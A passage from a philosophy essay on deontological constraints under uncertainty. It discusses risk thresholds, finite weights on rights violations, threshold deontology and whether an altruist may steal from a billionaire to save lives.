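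Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that adjusting the figure won't help. The proof covers any rule that judges an act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. No such rule can give a verdict in every case while permitting some risks, forbidding some acts that aren't certain to violate a right, and treating a series of acts the same as a single act with the same risks. Anyone who wants an absolute constraint has to give up one of these four features or let the verdict depend on what else the agent could do.

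### Counting risks person by person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that rights belong to individuals. Each skier has a right not to be killed if he is innocent, but nobody has a right against the combined 7.84 per cent risk, because no single person faces it. If the cut-off applies to each potential victim separately, the rescuer may shoot both. Courts can also stay open, even though they will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, because each innocent person's risk is small.

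An agent can get around a limit on risk by choosing victims at random, which keeps everyone's risk low. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it by any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more people than it killed. The example sets the limit at a 10 per cent risk.

| Tactic | Greatest risk of wrongful death for any one person | Average number of innocent deaths | Verdict |
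|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants may all be civilians | 10% | 50 | allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, picked at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | allowed |

If the soldier can choose only between the brother and the cities, he has to destroy a city.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar case. A man's car contains a virus that will escape if he drives to buy running shoes. The virus will almost certainly kill exactly one person, but nobody can tell who, so each person's risk is about one in 7 billion. Aboodi and his colleagues could answer that consequences still matter below the cut-off, and that a death is much worse than going without new shoes. That answer doesn't help with the soldier, because the consequences in his case are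 good enough to justify any of the tactics.

The original puzzle also arises when all the risks fall on one person. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) considers a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a separate drug that might harm her. If the doctor may impose a risk of at most 5 per cent and each drug carries a 4 per cent risk, each drug is permissible on its own, but the three together exceed the limit, with a combined risk of 11.5 per cent.

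### Finite weights

Huemer's own solution is to abandon absolute constraints. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of that violation counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. Suppose killing an innocent person weighs as much as 1,000 lives. A shot with a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person must save at least 40 people, and two such shots must save at least 80 in total. The weights add up, so there is no cut-off probability. By this standard, the rescuer may not shoot either skier to save ten people.

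The problem arises when *W* is very large. Pruss (2022) considers someone who would not violate a constraint even to save a million lives. She can save 10,000 people by an act that is probably permissible. But she has heard that a few morally sensitive people think a constraint forbids it, and she gives them a 1 per cent chance of being right. If *W* is more than a million lives, 1 per cent of it is more than 10,000, so she must let them all die. Pruss finds this very implausible. His case concerns doubt about morality rather than about the facts, but the arithmetic would be the same if she had a 1 per cent chance of killing someone by mistake. A lower *W* avoids this result, but it would also require her to knowingly violate the constraint when doing so would save somewhat fewer than a million people.

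Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, try to keep both absolute priorities and finite weights by capping the total value of lesser goods. In their example, saving one life matters more than curing any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach's thesis gives a life 10 units of value and lets the value of curing headaches rise towards 10 without reaching it. A donor who is sure of saving a life must then always do so. But a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, so if she could instead give to a charity that will certainly cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5 units, she should do that.

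The formula *w*/(1 + *w*) − *v*, under which no fortune makes up for a theft that is certain, works in the same way. A gift of $10 million raises the first term from 0.5 to 0.917, so the woman would accept it even if there were a 41 per cent chance that it was stolen. Multiplying the penalty for theft by 100 lowers that figure to about 0.4 per cent. The priority is absolute only when the violation is certain or likely enough, and whoever chooses the penalty sets that threshold.

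A ceiling also makes the value of an act depend on what came before it. Suppose the donor receives more money and faces the same choice again. If the headaches she has already cured count, curing another 10,000 adds almost nothing, and she should take her small chance of saving a life. If they don't count, she should cure headaches again. But then she could increase the calculated good of a donation just by paying it in instalments, since the count would restart from zero with each payment. Smith adds that a ceiling gives different people's suffering different weight. If the first headache counts for 1, the second for a half, the third for a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, but only because each person's pain counts for less than the previous person's.

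### Different kinds of act

Tenenbaum thinks multiplying a weight by a probability is a mistake for anyone who believes in constraints. The multiplication makes sense if the aim of morality is to produce as much of some value as possible, because an expected amount is then worth having. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a 10 per cent chance of saying something false is one-tenth as disrespectful.

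On Tenenbaum's view, constraints apply to kinds of act, such as killing someone, endangering someone or exposing someone to a trivial risk. Changing the risk can change which kind of act a person is performing, but the kinds don't correspond to ranges of probability. If Tenenbaum is a bad driver and an even worse shot, as he says, giving a man a lift might be more likely to kill him than firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering him. Ignorance also changes what a person can do. A man who has forgotten what he promised his wife can't keep his promise by buying yogurt just because that is most likely what he promised.

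Tenenbaum accepts that permissible acts can form an impermissible series. For example, an office worker sometimes brings his dog to work, although an unknown colleague has a severe allergy that could be triggered only by getting stuck with the dog in a lift. Each trip is permissible because the risk is tiny. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. An accident is now likely sooner or later, and he could no longer excuse it as a tragic coincidence, so it is wrong to bring the dog every day even though no single ride is wrong.

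This seems right about the dog, and most people think about cycling in traffic much the same way. But it gives little guidance about where a harmless habit becomes a dangerous one. Tenenbaum thinks such boundaries are vague, and that a tiny difference in risk can't turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. Seth Lazar is more optimistic about combining constraints with probabilities, and argues in *Duty and Doubt* that simple decision theory shouldn't deter deontologists.

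Smith proposes ignoring a risk altogether when it is abnormal enough, rather than when it is improbable enough. An outcome is abnormal, roughly, if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive to the chemist would need one, such as a burst tyre or a drunk driver. A particular ticket winning the lottery would not, even if it is less likely than the crash. The advantage is that abnormality doesn't add up the way probabilities do, so two risks that are each abnormal enough to ignore can also be ignored together.

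By contrast, a rule that ignores risks below a certain probability depends on how finely someone divides them. Barrington (2022) calls this partition sensitivity in *Deontological decision theory*. A 1 per cent chance of killing someone can be divided into a thousand separate chances of one in 100,000, each of which the rule might ignore. But Smith's measure seems to have the opposite fault. If every fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore, a delivery company could ignore the crashes in its next ten million journeys, although some are practically certain.

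### When enough is at stake

Absolute constraints are hard to accept even when nothing is uncertain. If a woman could save a city only by torturing one innocent person, an absolute constraint against torture would require her to let everyone there die. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints may be violated to prevent such a catastrophe.

Threshold deontologists think rights give way when enough is at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends the view in *Placing Blame* (1997), thinks it wrong to torture one innocent person to prevent the torture of two others, but not to prevent the destruction of a city. On his view, the constraint against torture stops being decisive somewhere between these cases. In *Normative Ethics* (1998), Shelly Kagan calls people with this view moderates and contrasts them with absolutists.

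A threshold can't be the same for every wrong. If it were 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to break a small promise to save 999 people. But a threshold that rises only with the harm to the victim wouldn't protect the billionaire. Suppose the good done must be at least 1,000 times the victim's loss. Losing $10 million lowers the billionaire's utility by only 0.01 units, so robbing him would be permitted if it produced at least 10 units, and giving the money to the villagers produces 647. A moderate who wants the constraint to protect him must base the threshold partly on how serious a wrong theft is.

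A moderate must also say what happens above the threshold. Suppose she may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, and exactly 1,000 people are in danger. If the constraint no longer applies once the threshold is met, she may kill 999 people to save the 1,000, since that leaves one more person alive. She can avoid this by requiring another 1,000 lives saved for each additional victim, so that she may kill only one person in this case.

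### Just below the line

Larry Alexander, another philosopher of law, argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any particular figure is arbitrary, since there is no reason to set the threshold at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. In his example, the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, so a rescuer may not kill one person to save them. But if she pushes someone else into danger, the total reaches 1,000, and she may now kill the one and save everybody else, including the person she pushed. Similarly, if one of 1,000 endangered people escapes by himself, the other 999 lose their chance of rescue, because the rescuer may no longer kill to save them.

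A moderate can answer that pushing the bystander violates his rights too, and that nobody may justify a killing by citing an emergency she deliberately made worse. This answer addresses the push, but not the volunteer who walks into danger to bring the number up to 1,000, or the man who escapes.

Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness by comparing the threshold to the number of stones needed to make a heap. Nobody can say exactly what that number is, but heaps exist, and three stones are not a heap. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that there is no threshold because we can't locate it. Vagueness also makes the odd cases less sharp, since no single life makes the difference between falling short of the threshold and reaching it. But it doesn't answer Alexander's question of why the blurred region lies around 1,000 rather than around 50.

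Another defence treats the threshold as the point where one reason begins to outweigh another. Someone who would pay up to $500,000 for a house has a limit, and nobody calls it arbitrary because she can't say why it isn't $501,000. On this account, the balance of reasons changes gradually, even though the agent's choice changes abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 999 is very slightly worse than letting them die, and killing one to save 1,001 is very slightly better.

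That makes the threshold much less mysterious, but it fits badly with how most people think about constraints. If killing one person to save 999 is seriously wrong, it isn't close to being permissible. The defence also turns the constraint into a large finite penalty on the agent's own violations, as in Huemer's proposal. Moderates who accept this can use one method for both risk and high stakes. Those who don't can insist that the constraint keeps its full force until the threshold, but they need another answer to Alexander.

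### Which benefits count

With a finite penalty of 3, the woman robbed the billionaire once the theft would bring her $20 million. Moderates would be unlikely to accept that as a sufficient reason. On most versions of their view, saving lives counts towards the threshold but the violator's own enrichment doesn't, so no amount of private gain would justify accepting offer 5.

The exclusion can't cover everything that benefits the violator. The philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think this is permissible, although he should pay for the damage afterwards. Saving his own life therefore counts towards justifying what he does, even though a chance to sell the furniture would not.

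The size of the gains and losses doesn't by itself explain the difference. Alex Voorhoeve proposes that a benefit to one person should count against another person's loss only if it is large enough relative to that loss. This gives the right result about the worker who would die to restore the World Cup broadcast, because no viewer's enjoyment is nearly as important as his life. But in offer 5 the woman gains far more than the billionaire loses, so the proposal doesn't rule out counting her gain.

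A better explanation is that the hiker needs the cabin and the woman only wants the money. He can tell the owner that anyone in his place would have died without it, and that the owner would want the same permission if he were lost in the snow, while she can say only that she would be richer. If need is what matters, the villagers are harder to classify, because with $11,000 each they aren't about to die, but another $10,000 would do them a lot of good. A moderate could reasonably count their gains or exclude them.

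### The altruist's claim

An altruist has a stronger case, because she can use the money to save lives. Suppose a charity can prevent a death for every $5,000 it receives. The billionaire's $10 million would then save 2,000 people. A hiker may break into a cabin to save one person, so the threshold for theft can't be very high. Even a moderate who set it at 100 lives for a theft of this size would have to admit that the altruist had passed it.

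Moderates can reply that she has other ways to save lives, while the hiker has no alternative. She could save 200 people with her own $1 million without violating anyone's rights, and she could raise more by working or by asking the billionaire. This is a good reason for her to start with her own money, but once she has given everything away and the billionaire has said no, robbing him would still save another 2,000 people.

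Moderates can also limit the exception to emergencies. If every life that money could save counted towards the threshold, it would always be exceeded, since people are always dying of things that money could prevent. The constraint against theft would then never protect a billionaire from being robbed for charity. Moderates who want to keep the constraint therefore need some such limit, but it is hard to explain why 2,000 people in the path of a flood should count for more than 2,000 who will die of malaria this year.

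The altruist may also be wrong about what she can achieve. Suppose that of every 50 people convinced that a theft would save 2,000 lives, only one is right and the others save nobody. On average, such a theft saves 40 lives, which is below the threshold of 100. Believing that she is cleverer than the others gives her little reason to think she is the exception, because presumably most of them believe the same about themselves.

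This works less well against someone whose aims are as large as Bankman-Fried's. If she thinks $10 million has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, and she counts a trillion possible future people, she will calculate that the theft saves a million lives on average. Even if she allows for the same one-in-50 chance of being right, the figure is 20,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, consequentialists and non-consequentialists both face the problem that tiny probabilities of astronomical stakes can dominate decisions. If the weights are finite, a large enough aim will exceed any threshold, however unlikely it is to succeed.

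Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, for any sure gain and any tiny probability, some larger prize at that probability is better. Moderates can avoid recklessness by putting a ceiling on the value of saving lives. Let saving *n* people be worth

500 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/500))

which is close to *n* when *n* is small but never reaches 500. If the theft still counts for 100, the altruist needs more than a one-in-five chance of success to justify it, however many people she hopes to save. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is nowhere near enough.

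But the ceiling affects her other decisions too, including those that violate nobody's rights. On this formula, saving 1,000 people for certain is worth 432, while an 80 per cent chance of saving all 8 billion people on Earth is worth 400, so she would save the thousand if she had to choose.
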